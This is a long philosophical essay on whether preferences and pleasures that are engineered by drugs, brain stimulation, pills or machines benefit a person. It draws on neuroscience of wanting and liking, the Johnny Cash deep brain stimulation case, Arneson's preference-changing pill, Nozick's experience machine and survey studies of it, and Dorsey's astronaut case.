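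Pallies and Dietz describe Bob, who loses his job, walks home in freezing rain, breaks a toe, loses his girlfriend and cries himself to sleep. Bob has a twin whose day feels exactly the same from the inside, including the self-belittling thoughts on the walk home, but who has favourable attitudes wherever Bob has unfavourable ones. If pleasantness depends on a person's attitudes, and those attitudes can differ while the experiences feel the same, then the twin could have had a very pleasant day. Pallies and Dietz find this almost impossible to make sense of. A defender of the theory might say that favourable attitudes would give the twin different thoughts, and so a different day. They answer that this only makes such a pair of twins unlikely, while the defender needs them to be impossible.

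If instead the attitude always comes with some feeling, the twins' days cannot feel the same, and the difficulty disappears. But the attitude theorist must then accept that there are feelings that accompany every pleasure, and the main objection to the felt-quality theory was that nobody could find any. He might reply that these feelings need not resemble one another, and that they are united by disposing a person to continue what she is doing. Pallies and Dietz point out that a felt-quality theorist can say the same.

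If attraction need not feel like anything, the technician could make the arrival of paperclips a pleasure for the woman without changing how her days feel. Few people would want that operation. But he cannot make paperclips truly appeal to her without also changing her experience if attraction always involves a feeling. Bob's twin makes this second view more believable, and that view leaves a smaller difference between modified preferences and modified experiences than the original comparison suggested.

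### Wanting and liking in the brain

Neuroscientists have found evidence that pursuing something and enjoying it depend on partly different processes in the brain. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that brain systems using the chemical dopamine produce the motivation to get drugs and other rewards, but not the pleasure of consuming them. They suggested that in some vulnerable people, drugs make these systems lastingly oversensitive, so the person wants the drug more and more without liking it more. Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the theory's record and reply to its critics in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. According to *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, liking may even decline as the urge grows, and the urge can persist for years after a person stops taking the drug.

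Berridge and Robinson write "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean this kind of motivation. As *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains, wanting in the ordinary sense has a goal that the person could state. "Wanting" is an urge triggered by cues, and its strength depends on the person's learned associations with the cue and the current state of her dopamine systems. A man who has sincerely resolved never to smoke again may still feel this urge when he sees a lighter.

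Much of the evidence comes from rats. Since rats cannot report what they enjoy, researchers film their faces. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes the method, which works because rodents, human infants and other primates make many of the same expressions when they taste something sweet, and different ones when they taste something bitter. Peciña and Berridge injected a drug that acts like an opioid into many small sites in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that is involved in reward. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that the drug tripled the rats' liking reactions to sugar at sites within one area of about a cubic millimetre. At sites in another area, towards the back, it reduced them, and elsewhere it made no difference. But injections at every site made the rats eat two to eight times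 their usual amount.

The injections towards the back made the rats eat more but, judging by their facial expressions, made sweetness less pleasant to them. This is good evidence that pursuit can increase without an increase in enjoyment. The experiment is much weaker evidence that enjoyment can increase without an increase in pursuit, because the injections that increased liking also increased eating. All of these results are compatible with the view that enjoying something always involves some desire for it.

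Later work has complicated the earlier account without overturning it. Researchers have found more sites where stimulation increases liking. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* reports one in the olfactory tubercle, a neighbouring region. A recent review, *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, describes the circuits for wanting and liking as overlapping but distinct. Because the circuits overlap, anyone attempting what the technician does may well disturb one while operating on the other.

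### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with drugs that replace dopamine or imitate it. Some patients who take them begin to gamble compulsively, despite having shown little interest in it before. Robinson and Berridge discuss a related condition, dopamine dysregulation syndrome, in which patients crave the medication itself much as addicts crave a drug. Their theory suggests that the gambling starts because the medication makes the sight of a slot machine far more compelling, even if it doesn't make winning any more enjoyable.

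If that explanation is right, these patients are the closest medical parallel to the woman whose craving came from a technician, because a chemical altered their wants without first giving them a reason or a pleasure. But most of the evidence comes from doctors' observations of patients they are already treating. These patients take the drugs because they are ill, and those on higher doses may differ from others in many ways besides the dose. Their pursuit of gambling clearly changed, but it is much less clear whether their experience of it changed too, since winning might also have become more thrilling. The drug also does not determine that the craving will be for gambling. A patient still has to come across a casino or a betting website, and what he finds there may help shape what he craves.

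### The patient who came to love Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006 surgeons placed electrodes on both sides of his brain to stimulate the nucleus accumbens, the same region as in the rat experiments. His anxiety lessened within six weeks, and he then had behavioural therapy. Over six months his score on a standard scale of obsessive-compulsive symptoms fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild), and he began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

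Music had never mattered much to him. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About six months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years without tiring of it. He especially liked the recordings from the 1970s and 1980s, when Cash's voice was fuller, and he felt like the hero of a film as he paced the room to them. But whenever the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

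Mantione and colleagues consider whether the stimulation acted on a preference for this kind of music in the nucleus accumbens, changed how wider brain networks respond to rhythm and tone, or worked through the patient's new self-confidence, which Cash's songs seemed to suit. They doubt that the music was a new obsession, because he enjoyed it, felt no anxiety before listening and did not mind when he could not play it.

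This is a report on one man, and nobody appears to have switched the stimulators on and off without his knowledge to see what he would play. His old tastes returned when the batteries failed, which strongly suggests that the current sustained his new taste. It does not show how, since his confidence may also have depended on the current.

Mr B.'s preference and his experience both changed. The doctors did not set out to make him love Johnny Cash, and he had to hear a song before he wanted to hear more. He could say what he liked about the voice and which decades he preferred. In these respects he resembles the gamelan listener more than the paperclip-wanter. But an ordinary fan who played the same few songs for years would probably grow tired of them, and Mr B. never did. His liking for Cash responded to what he heard, but perhaps less than an ordinary fan's would have.

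The case also does not settle what pleasure is. A felt-quality theorist will say that the current made Cash's songs feel better to the patient, and that he wanted to hear them for that reason. Heathwood can say that the current made the patient want to be hearing those sounds while he heard them, and that this desire was his enjoyment.

### Choosing a holiday blind

Preferences can change without electrodes. Since an experiment by Jack Brehm in 1956, psychologists have found that after people choose between two things they rated equally, they often rate the chosen one higher. Critics replied that ratings are imprecise. Someone who rates Greece and Thailand equally may already like Greece slightly more, in which case her choice and her second rating both reflect that preference.

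In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) designed an experiment to rule this out. Twenty-one people imagined a holiday at each of 80 destinations and rated how happy they would be there, from 1 to 6. The researchers then told them that pairs of destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to choose the left or the right one, but only meaningless symbols flashed up. After each choice, the computer showed two destinations, most often a pair the person had rated equally, and marked the one they had supposedly chosen. Everyone then rated all the destinations again.

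Ratings of the "chosen" destinations rose slightly, and ratings of the rejected ones did not change. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the choice, and the ratings did not shift. The participants therefore came to favour places because they believed they had chosen them, although nothing about the places had guided the choice. The effect was small, and the choices were hypothetical.

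Nobody went on holiday, so no experience of the destinations changed. A preference, in the sense of wanting something for its own sake, may not have changed either. The participants were predicting how happy they would be, so they may have changed a belief about what they would enjoy while still wanting an enjoyable holiday. One explanation that Sharot and colleagues discuss is that people infer what they like from what they see themselves choose. If so, the participants made a reasonable inference from false information, and might have reversed it on learning that no destinations had been on the screen. Another explanation is that people are uncomfortable committing themselves to one of two equal options and adjust their evaluations to fit their choice. That adjustment might well survive learning about the trick.

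Other experiments change preferences while giving participants even less to reason about. In *A Neural Pathway for Nonreinforced Preference Change*, Schonberg and Katz review a method in which pictures of snacks and other items appear one at a time, some followed by a tone. Participants press a button as fast as they can when they hear the tone, and get no reward for it. Later they tend to prefer the items that came with the tone, and the effect can last for months. The tone gives them no information about the snack and no taste of it. But Schonberg and Katz caution that the lack of an external reward does not rule out an internal one, and a quick response might be faintly satisfying in itself. The manipulation may therefore still have changed the preference through some small experience.

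### Being driven and being attracted

The gamblers and Mr B. both pursued something new, but only Mr B. clearly enjoyed it. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes being disposed to pursue a thing, which he calls behavioural desire, from finding it truly appealing. The strength of a behavioural desire depends on what the person would choose the thing over, while the strength of an attraction depends on how much the thing appeals to her. On his theory of wellbeing, only getting what truly appeals to a person makes her better off.

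Warren Quinn's example of the radio man shows how far preferences can be separated from experiences. The man is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. Quinn could not see how this gave the man any reason to turn on radios, even when he would lose nothing by doing so. Heathwood adds that the man would have a reason to turn on a radio if doing so benefited him, and concludes that it does not.

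A more ordinary case supports the distinction. A smoker who is quitting spends a month craving cigarettes and refusing them. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, since he chooses not to smoke. Yet he will say the month was miserable, because smoking appealed to him throughout and not smoking held no appeal. A theory that counted only his choices would imply that he had a good month.

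Heathwood thinks that nothing would be good or bad for a being to which nothing appealed, even if it reached its goals. He considers a being that plays chess to win but is indifferent to winning and losing. If nothing appealed to it, it would win as the chess computer Deep Blue does. Someone might object that reaching a goal must be worth something even to a person who feels no enthusiasm for it. Heathwood suspects that people who think the chess player benefits from winning are imagining someone like Spock in *Star Trek*, who in fact has feelings and cares about things.

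The rat experiments raise some difficulty for this account. Rats that eat more while liking the taste less are pursuing food without enjoying it, and Heathwood can say that their desire is merely behavioural. But *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* describes "wanting" as making cues for reward conspicuous and appealing. Something can apparently look attractive to an addict and then give him little pleasure. Heathwood could treat this like the childhood cereal and say that the appeal goes as soon as the addict has the thing. That is plausible for some addicts. But if he says the appeal must have gone only because there is no pleasure, he is using pleasure to decide when someone is truly attracted, and the claim that truly wanted experiences are pleasant tells us much less than it seemed to. He does offer the link with pleasure as a way to identify attraction,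 though he thinks desire is more basic than pleasure.

### The driven woman and the delighted woman

The paperclip case has two versions. In one, the technician gives the woman only a disposition to collect paperclips. She leaves a friend's birthday party to buy a box of them and feels dismayed as she goes. In the other, each delivery delights her. She enjoys running her fingers through the paperclips and looks forward to the next box.

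An economist who judges benefit only by choices has to say that paperclips benefit both women, and by a great deal if both choose them over almost everything else. On Heathwood's account, they do not benefit the driven woman at all. She also loses a great deal from the operation, because she keeps leaving friends who still appeal to her. The question of whether to trust her verdict hardly arises, since if asked about the paperclips, she may well say that she cannot think why she collects them.

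The delighted woman's testimony is better evidence, because when she says that she enjoys the deliveries, she is reporting on her own experience, and she would probably have noticed if they had bored her. If Heathwood's theory is correct, the link is closer still, because being pleased about the paperclips consists in truly wanting them and believing that she has them. A felt-quality theorist will still want a record of her moods, because his theory allows that the technician could have made her praise paperclips sincerely while feeling nothing.

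If the record shows that she is delighted, a hedonist has no reason to deny that the deliveries are good for her, whatever caused her delight. Heathwood takes the same view of Parfit's addict, who wakes each morning wanting a drug. If the drug truly appeals to him and has none of the harms of real addiction, giving him the desire is more like introducing him to a new food or hobby. For a fair comparison, the technician would have to leave the paperclip-wanter's work and friendships as they were and add only the pleasure of an evening with her paperclips. A hedonist would consider that about as good for her as an evening of gamelan.

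A broader claim, such as that paperclips make her happier than her friends ever did, deserves less trust because she would be judging by her new taste, like the wine connoisseur who would refuse to give up her refined palate.

Suppose instead that the technician leaves her wants alone and changes her brain so that handling paperclips feels wonderful. She discovers this the next time she clips some papers together, and then wants more paperclips because of what she felt. This change is experience-led, even though someone engineered the experience, and it is not very different from what happened to Mr B. If the pleasure faded, she would probably lose interest, so her preference is connected to how paperclips affect her in a way that the original craving was not.

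Some philosophers will still distrust her delight. If "delight" means only a favourable attitude towards her paperclips, Pallies and Dietz's argument about Bob gives them one reason, since she might have that attitude without her days feeling any better. That reason no longer applies if her delight is something she feels. Even then, an objective list theorist will distrust it because he thinks paperclips are a poor thing to delight in.

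Heathwood describes a theory, based on a suggestion of Parfit's, that would satisfy such a critic. It assigns a number to each thing a person might take pleasure in, according to how worthy that thing is of being desired. Pleasure in a worthless thing may then add nothing to her wellbeing or even reduce it. Heathwood doesn't think the theory is needed. He thinks a life spent on unworthy pleasures can be high in wellbeing but low in dignity or achievement, and that people mistake the lack of dignity or achievement for a lack of wellbeing.

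The hedonist can agree that her delight is no evidence that paperclips are worth enjoying, because he thinks the delight itself is what is good for her. Others think that pleasure benefits a person only when its object is worth enjoying. On their view, her delight is as doubtful as her craving was, because the technician would have produced it whatever the object was worth.

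## The argument that engineered preferences count as much as any others

On the simplest preference theory, a person's wellbeing is the sum of her satisfied desires. It doesn't matter whether the things she desires, such as paperclips, are worth enjoying, or how she came to desire them. Arneson (2006) argues in *Desire Formation and Human Good* that anyone who holds this theory must also accept that changing what a person wants is, in principle, as good for her as giving her what she already wants.

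### Changing the world or changing the desires

Arneson opens with Heathcliff and Catherine, the lovers in *Wuthering Heights*. Long after Catherine has died, Heathcliff's life still revolves around his love for her, and his frustration leads him to harm other people. Since nobody can bring her back, he can get more of what he wants only if his desires change.

The general argument runs as follows:

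1. A person's wellbeing consists in the satisfaction of her desires, with stronger desires counting for more.
2. Satisfaction increases if someone changes the world to fit her desires, and it also increases if someone changes her desires to fit the world.
3. If wellbeing consists in satisfaction, two changes that produce the same amount of it are equally good for her.
4. So in principle, changing her desires is as good a way to benefit her as changing the world.

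The words "in principle" allow for practical differences. A treatment that changed Heathcliff's desires might have side effects, and it is usually easier to give a child an apple than to make her want the banana on the table. But these practical differences give no reason to think that a satisfied desire is worth less because it is new.

People already act on the second premise. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke describes a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve. Her parents might try to interest her in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. Most people would think this was kind. But Ann would come to love painting by trying it, and would give it up if it bored her, so the example supports only changing desires through experience. To support his conclusion about desires in general, Arneson needs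 a case in which desires change without new experiences, and he imagines a pill that changes them directly.

### What the pill does to the total

Heathwood (2005) states the simplest version of the preference-satisfaction theory in *The Problem of Defective Desires*. On this version, a satisfied desire adds its strength to a person's wellbeing, and a frustrated one subtracts it.

Take a woman who has three desires, each for its own sake. She wants to play the cello well (strength 5), to be reconciled with her brother (strength 4) and to live by the sea (strength 3). She plays well and has a house on the coast, but her brother will not speak to her. Her total is

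5 − 4 + 3 = 4.

Now she takes a pill that replaces all three desires with a single desire for paperclips, of strength 10. She has plenty of paperclips, so her total is 10. According to the simple theory, the pill has more than doubled her wellbeing.

If her brother telephoned and made up with her, her total would be 5 + 4 + 3 = 12, so the theory ranks reconciliation above the paperclip pill. But a different pill could also bring her total to 12. It would leave her preferences about the cello and the sea alone, and replace her wish to be reconciled with an equally strong wish never to hear from her brother again, which is already satisfied. The theory therefore counts the reconciliation and the pill that makes her glad of the estrangement as equally good for her, as Arneson's argument predicts.

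Measuring desire satisfaction differently does not help much. If the measure is the proportion of her desires that are satisfied, weighted by strength, instead of the total, the paperclip pill raises it from two thirds (8 out of 12) to 100%. Fehige's view, which counts only frustrations, does not rule out the pill either, because her score rises from −4 to zero.

The simple theory does give her one reason for caution, because desires can fade. Heathwood requires that a person still want a thing while she is getting it, so paperclips stop benefiting her once she tires of them. Suppose the totals above are for one year and she has thirty years to live. Without the pill she can expect 30 × 4 = 120. If the craving lasted ten years and left her wanting nothing, the pill would give her only 10 × 10 = 100. Heathwood makes a similar point about people with undemanding tastes, who may be worse off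 than lovers of Mozart because they get bored sooner or never want anything as intensely. But these are facts about how human desires usually behave, and a good enough pill would give her a craving that lasted.

It is less clear what makes the craving's strength 10. If a desire's strength is what a person would give up to satisfy it, a woman with only one desire has nothing to give up, and her craving can't be compared with her earlier desires. The preference theorist can say instead that strength is how much a thing appeals to her. That makes sense even for a single desire, but someone still has to compare how much paperclips appeal to her now with how much the cello did before, and her choices can't show this. The difficulty affects the figure of 10 more than the argument, because the pill that altered only her feelings about her brother left her other desires in place for comparison.

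### The bare person

John Rawls thought theories of this kind assume an unattractive picture of people. He described a "bare person", who treats all her commitments as replaceable. In a passage Zinke quotes, Rawls says such a person must be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims", and even willing to abandon her attachments and loyalties when that promises her more satisfaction overall.

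The cellist is not a bare person, because she doesn't want her brother back as a means to having a satisfied desire. If a pill could make her equally satisfied without him, a bare person in her place would care only about whether it was reliable. The cellist would probably tell the person offering it that they had missed the point.

A preference theorist can reply that his theory describes what makes a life go well and does not require anyone to deliberate like a bare person. Somebody who was always ready to give up her brother for a better bargain might be only weakly attached to him, and get less satisfaction from having a brother at all. This reply explains why people do better with loyalties than without them, and so why it may be a bad idea to look for pills. But once the cellist has a pill available that is known to satisfy her preferences better overall, the theorist has to say that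 her loyalty is now reducing her wellbeing. Dorsey's reply to Arneson on this point depends on whether the cellist's desires before or after the change should determine what is good for her.

### The experience machine and the desire machine

The pill resembles Nozick's better-known experience machine, which philosophers have long used to argue against hedonism. In Nozick's 1989 version, a person can connect to the machine for the rest of her life and have whatever experiences she likes, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her in return. She will not remember connecting, so she cannot have her experiences spoiled by knowing they are simulated. Friendly beings from another galaxy look after the machines, so nobody has to stay behind to help others. Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and many philosophers concluded that something besides the quality of a person's experiences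 must matter to how well her life goes.

In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) describes a counterpart to the experience machine for preference theories. The machine performs minor neurosurgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens, and she then returns to the real world. If it rains on her holiday, she wants rain, and if she loses her job, she wants to have lost it. Nothing frustrates her, but because she never wants anything to be different, she stops trying to change things and becomes lethargic.

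| Theory | Experience machine | Desire machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Enter | Enter, if getting what she wants makes her experiences more pleasant |
| Simple preference-satisfaction theory | Stay out, if she wants real friends and real achievements | Enter |
| Objective list theory | Stay out, if the list includes real friendship or knowledge of the world | Stay out, if the list includes achievement |

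The simple preference theory gives different answers for the two machines because only the desire machine changes what a person wants. In the experience machine, a woman who wants to be reconciled with her brother will believe that she is, but her desire is frustrated because he is still not speaking to her. The desire machine would instead give her desires that the world satisfies as it is.

Forrester says that her experiences will also be uniformly positive, so he thinks hedonism recommends the desire machine too. But if pleasure is a feeling, that conclusion depends on whether the surgery would make a wet holiday, for example, feel any better.

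Counting only informed desires does not clearly exclude hers, just as it did not clearly exclude the craving for paperclips, because she could know exactly how unpleasant the weather was and still want it. Zinke likewise thinks it can be right to change even ideal preferences.

Forrester thinks that the desire machine may be worse than the experience machine. In his view, a person in the experience machine is pitiable because everything that matters to her rests on a falsehood, which is a fact about her circumstances, while a person who has been through the desire machine is pitiable because of what she has become. His solution is to give more weight to desires that fit their objects, which means rejecting the idea that a person's desires alone determine what is good for her.

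The pill that made the cellist want paperclips is less extreme than the desire machine. It gave her one desire that is easy to satisfy, and did not make her approve of famines. She might be busy and ambitious, with plans for a larger collection. So an objection to the desire machine based only on the lethargy it causes does not apply to the pill.

### Whether the experience machine also troubles preference theories

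Preference theorists have usually thought the experience machine is a problem only for hedonists. Bramble questions this in *The Experience Machine* (2016), and so do Lowe and Stenberg, who argue that if the machine is a serious objection to hedonism, it is also one to preference theories.

Some people would like to connect to the experience machine. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, the standard preference theory implies that these people would be better off in it. If the thought experiment shows that a simulated life is poor for everyone, the theory is wrong about these people. A preference theorist can answer that it shows only that a simulated life is poor for those who want a real one. But if he denies that the majority's intuition applies to the minority, he can hardly complain when a hedonist explains that intuition away.

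Lowe and Stenberg also ask whether someone who accepts a preference theory should want to acquire the desire to connect. Suppose that before she enters the experience machine, the cellist takes a pill like Arneson's that makes her indifferent to real music, her real brother and the real sea. All she now wants, with strength 10, is a particular course of experiences, and the machine provides them. The simple theory gives her 10, just as it did with the paperclips. Her desire for a real brother was by itself a sufficient reason to stay out of the machine, but the pill can remove it. So if someone could change her desires first, the theory gives her no lasting reason to stay out.

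### What surveys find about the experience machine

The objection to hedonism relies on people refusing to connect to the experience machine, and doing so for the right reason. Researchers have tested both. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave questionnaires to four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original version, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter description of the machine, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71 per cent of their subjects preferred reality.

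Some of the students who refused were not really answering Nozick's question. About a third of them rejected something the scenario told them to assume, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent objected that coming out of the machine every two years, as in Nozick's 1974 version, would be depressing. Weijers also set aside about 10 per cent for imagining things not in the scenario, such as a frightening machine. According to the encyclopedia, this is partly unfair, because some of these students had called the machine unnatural, and its artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

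Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question by telling students that they had been living in an experience machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose to return to reality when told nothing about their real lives, compared with 13 per cent when told that they were really in a maximum security prison. Students told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco split evenly.

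The Monaco result is the most informative, because half the students chose to stay even though life in Monaco would have been real and presumably more luxurious than the life they knew. Anyone who cared about reality, pleasure, or both should have been keen to go. De Brigard's explanation is that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still defends this explanation and adds that people may also be averse to risk.

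De Brigard's samples were small. The prison version was answered by 24 students, three of whom chose reality, which is compatible with a true figure between about 3 and 32 per cent. Weijers notes that differences between the samples may partly explain the contrast between this group and his own 84 per cent. Basil Smith criticised the study for its size and for saying too little about how De Brigard ran it. Smith ran his own version with a broader range of people in two countries, stressing that they would have to start life anew in reality. In his study, 71 per cent chose to remain in the machine, compared with 59 per cent in De Brigard's closest equivalent.

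Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo in a different way, by asking about a stranger called Boris. In an early test on first-year philosophy and business students in Wellington, 45 out of 93 (48 per cent) thought that Boris should connect. In a version designed so that neither option was the status quo for Boris, 75 out of 124 (60 per cent) thought so. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Weijers found that his changes to Nozick's scenario together reduced support for reality by about 40 percentage points. He attributes 16 of these to removing distractions, 12 to asking about a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo.

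Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that trained philosophers are not immune to such mistakes. According to the encyclopedia, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had, by his count, misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39 per cent of lay people. He also discusses people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

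In an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers concluded that an irrational preference for things to stay the same best explains why people refuse. That preference may not be entirely irrational. Smith suggested that De Brigard's students wanted to keep their existing relationships, which *Experience machine experiments* describes as possibly prudent. A student who stays in the machine for a girlfriend who is part of the program may be making a mistake, but she has a reason beyond familiarity.

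The surveys do not vindicate hedonism. If they did, nearly everyone should have recommended the machine to Boris, but only 60 per cent of the most favourable group did. Weijers himself thinks that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence either way. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly reports that hedonists can point to several variants in which people show no widespread preference for reality. The lack of a widespread preference weakens Nozick's objection, but it does not show that people agree with hedonism.

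Baber's *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* (2008) goes further and argues that no result of the thought experiment could support or refute any theory of wellbeing. Asking people whether they would connect to the machine is a sensible test only if their preferences determine what is good for them, which preference theorists believe and hedonists deny. An evidential theorist can reply that he needs only the weaker assumption that people's choices are some guide to what is good for them. But Baber's point does expose a problem for a preference theorist who cites the cellist's refusal to take the pill as proof that it would be bad for her, because he is relying on a desire that the pill would remove.

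### Whether the same attachment explains resistance to the pill

If people refuse the experience machine largely because they are used to their lives, perhaps they refuse Arneson's pill because they are used to their desires. None of these surveys asked about such a pill, but De Brigard's method is easy to adapt. In the adapted version, a doctor tells the cellist that she took the pill twenty years ago. He says that before then she loved only paperclips, and that her feelings for music, the sea and her brother all came from the pill. He offers her an antidote that will restore her old love of paperclips and give her a higher total of satisfied desire.

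Probably few people would take the antidote. If people refuse the pill when they have ordinary desires, and also refuse the antidote when they believe a pill gave them those desires, their refusals depend on whatever desires they happen to have. De Brigard found this pattern.

But attachment to one's desires is harder to dismiss as a bias than attachment to one's surroundings. A student who turns down Monaco could find that life there suits the desires she already has. The cellist refuses the antidote because it would make her stop caring about her brother, and as long as she cares about him, she has a reason to refuse it.

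Asking about Boris would help, because people have no attachment to a stranger's desires. If they still advised him against the pill in a version where neither set of desires was his status quo, something else would have to explain their advice. They might think paperclips are a poor thing to live for, or they might be imagining Boris's life with their own desires in place. Heathwood warns against this second mistake when he discusses a life that most readers would find disgusting. He says it is no good imagining yourself in that life with all your current desires, because the person who lives it wants to be there.

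### Accepting the conclusion

A preference theorist can agree with Arneson that the pill would make the cellist better off. In his 2005 paper, Heathwood defends artificially aroused desires in general, though he does not discuss the pill. His example is a man who watches infomercials late at night and ends up wanting nothing more than a haircutting device that attaches to a vacuum cleaner.

Heathwood thinks such desires usually seem worthless for reasons the theory can explain. Often the desire has gone by the time the parcel arrives, so no desire is satisfied and the device does the man no good. In other cases he still likes the device, but buying it broke his budget and frustrated other desires that matter more to him. If neither happens, and he is glad to see the device and stays satisfied with it, Heathwood says he is better off. The objectionable way he acquired the desire does not make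 the desire itself defective.

Some people will say that the man does not "really" want the device, because the desire does not belong to his true self. Heathwood can make sense of this only as the claim that the desire conflicts with many of the man's other desires. If it does, satisfying it may well be bad for him overall, and the theory already accounts for that.

This reply works well for the infomercial but less well for the pill. In the original paperclip case, the woman may still have wants that conflict with her craving, such as a wish to see her friends. The cellist has none, because the pill removed them all. By Heathwood's test, her love of paperclips is therefore perfectly authentic, more so than most people's loves, which conflict with other things they want. The test also implies that a pill that removed only some of her old desires would leave her with a less authentic craving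 than one that removed them all, which seems backwards.

Heathwood can also point out that his conclusion does not imply that anyone should give the cellist the pill, because a theory of wellbeing does not by itself determine what anyone morally ought to do. He also thinks the simple theory is probably false, though because of cases like Parfit's stranger, in which a person never learns that her desire has come true, and not because of artificial or pointless desires.

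Arneson thinks the conclusion still makes people uneasy because they assume that some things are objectively more worth having than others. On that assumption, a woman who swaps music and a brother for paperclips has made a bad exchange even if she ends up more satisfied. A preference theorist denies that there are any such objective values, so if he shares the unease, he has to explain it another way or reconsider his theory.

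We can test Arneson's diagnosis by changing what the pill installs. Suppose it replaces the cellist's three desires with a love of mathematics, again of strength 10, and she has the talent and leisure to satisfy it. The total is the same as with paperclips, but many people will find this pill much less disturbing, and the diagnosis explains why. Some unease will probably remain because she no longer cares about her brother, and a preference theorist may be able to explain that by appealing to what she wanted before. But he cannot explain why mathematics seems so much better than paperclips, unless he thinks that people are confusing a good life with an admirable one.

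### Making a starving man want to die

The argument becomes more alarming when one person can change the desires of others. Preference utilitarians add a moral principle that a theory of wellbeing lacks, which is that an action is morally good if it maximises the satisfaction of everyone's preferences. Zinke gives the example of Ben, who is starving. Somebody could feed him, or could make him want to die and let him starve. Under the utilitarian's principle, feeding him is better only if it satisfies more preferences.

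In this extreme form, the case is less damaging than it looks. Food would keep Ben alive for years, in which he could satisfy other desires. Heathwood's version of the theory also counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when what he wants comes about. A dead man has no desires, so Ben's wish to be dead would never count as satisfied.

Hunger that does not kill is a harder case. Suppose a charity can afford either to feed one hungry person or to give pills to a hundred. Each of them wants to eat properly, with strength 8. Feeding one person turns a frustrated desire (−8) into a satisfied one (+8), which adds 16 to the total. Each pill replaces the desire for food with an equally strong desire to stay hungry, which also adds 16, so a hundred pills add 1,600. Someone who favors feeding the one person will object that hungry people also want to work, play with their children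 and stay well, and that hunger prevents all of this. That is true, but the manufacturer can make the pill change those desires too.

Another natural objection is that people do not want anyone to tamper with their preferences. Zinke replies that this is also a preference, and that the engineer can change it first. If a person has further preferences about that preference, the engineer should start with the highest-order one or change them all at once. The only preference the engineer would still violate is one against changing that very preference, and satisfying enough other preferences would outweigh this.

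Zinke then takes the reasoning to its conclusion by imagining a preference adjustment machine, which resembles Forrester's but is meant for everybody. It deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates preferences of maximum strength for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone connected to the machine will passionately want it to be even. According to the utilitarian principle, people would have a duty to connect themselves and one another. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, though she accepts that some readers may not mind it.

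She thinks it is sometimes right to change people's preferences. Ann's parents were right to interest her in something other than singing. Later, Ann wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains and her husband wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and will not go separately, so the best thing a friend can do may be to persuade one of them to prefer the other's choice.

Zinke suggests that we should satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only when we cannot satisfy them, a rule that would fit these judgements. The charity would have to feed everyone it could before handing out any pills. It might still give pills to the ninety-nine people it could not afford to feed, which many will find hard to accept. Zinke worries that preference utilitarians cannot justify the rule. Its appeal seems to come from respect for people's autonomy, or from the thought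 that they should shape their own preferences, but preference utilitarians hold that only the amount of satisfaction matters. To put existing preferences ahead of those a pill could create, they would have to explain why it matters which preferences a person had first.

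## Whether the preferences before or after the change decide

Once someone has changed a person's preferences, we can judge whether the change was good for her by what she wanted before or by what she wants now. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu discusses a case by the philosopher Dale Dorsey in which these two standards conflict even though the desires involved are ordinary. Faith is an admired Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She has the skill and the training, and only one set of tests remains. She can take the tests, or she can take a pill that will permanently replace her desire to be an astronaut with a desire to be an Air Force pilot, which she already is.

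To keep the case simple, Yu supposes that Faith would pass the tests, that she has no desire now to be a pilot, and that the new desire would be just as strong as the old one. If each desire has a strength of 5, the simple preference theory gives her 5 for becoming an astronaut and 5 for taking the pill, so as far as her own good is concerned, she might as well toss a coin. Most people think she should take the tests. Someone who shares Arneson's diagnosis might say that these people are assuming astronauts have the better job. But Dorsey observes that tossing a coin still seems wrong even if we stipulate that the two careers are equally worthwhile.

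### Growing up and selling out

The tests are the better option if we judge both by what Faith wants now, because she wants to be an astronaut and only the tests will make her one. But this standard is hard to accept as a general rule, because it implies that growing up is bad for people. A girl of six might want above all to live with her parents for ever, collect stickers and never eat an olive. At thirty she lives two hundred miles from them with her husband, works in a hospital, has thrown out the stickers and loves olives. Judged by what she wanted at six, her life has gone wrong in every respect, and a pill that froze her preferences at that age would have been good for her.

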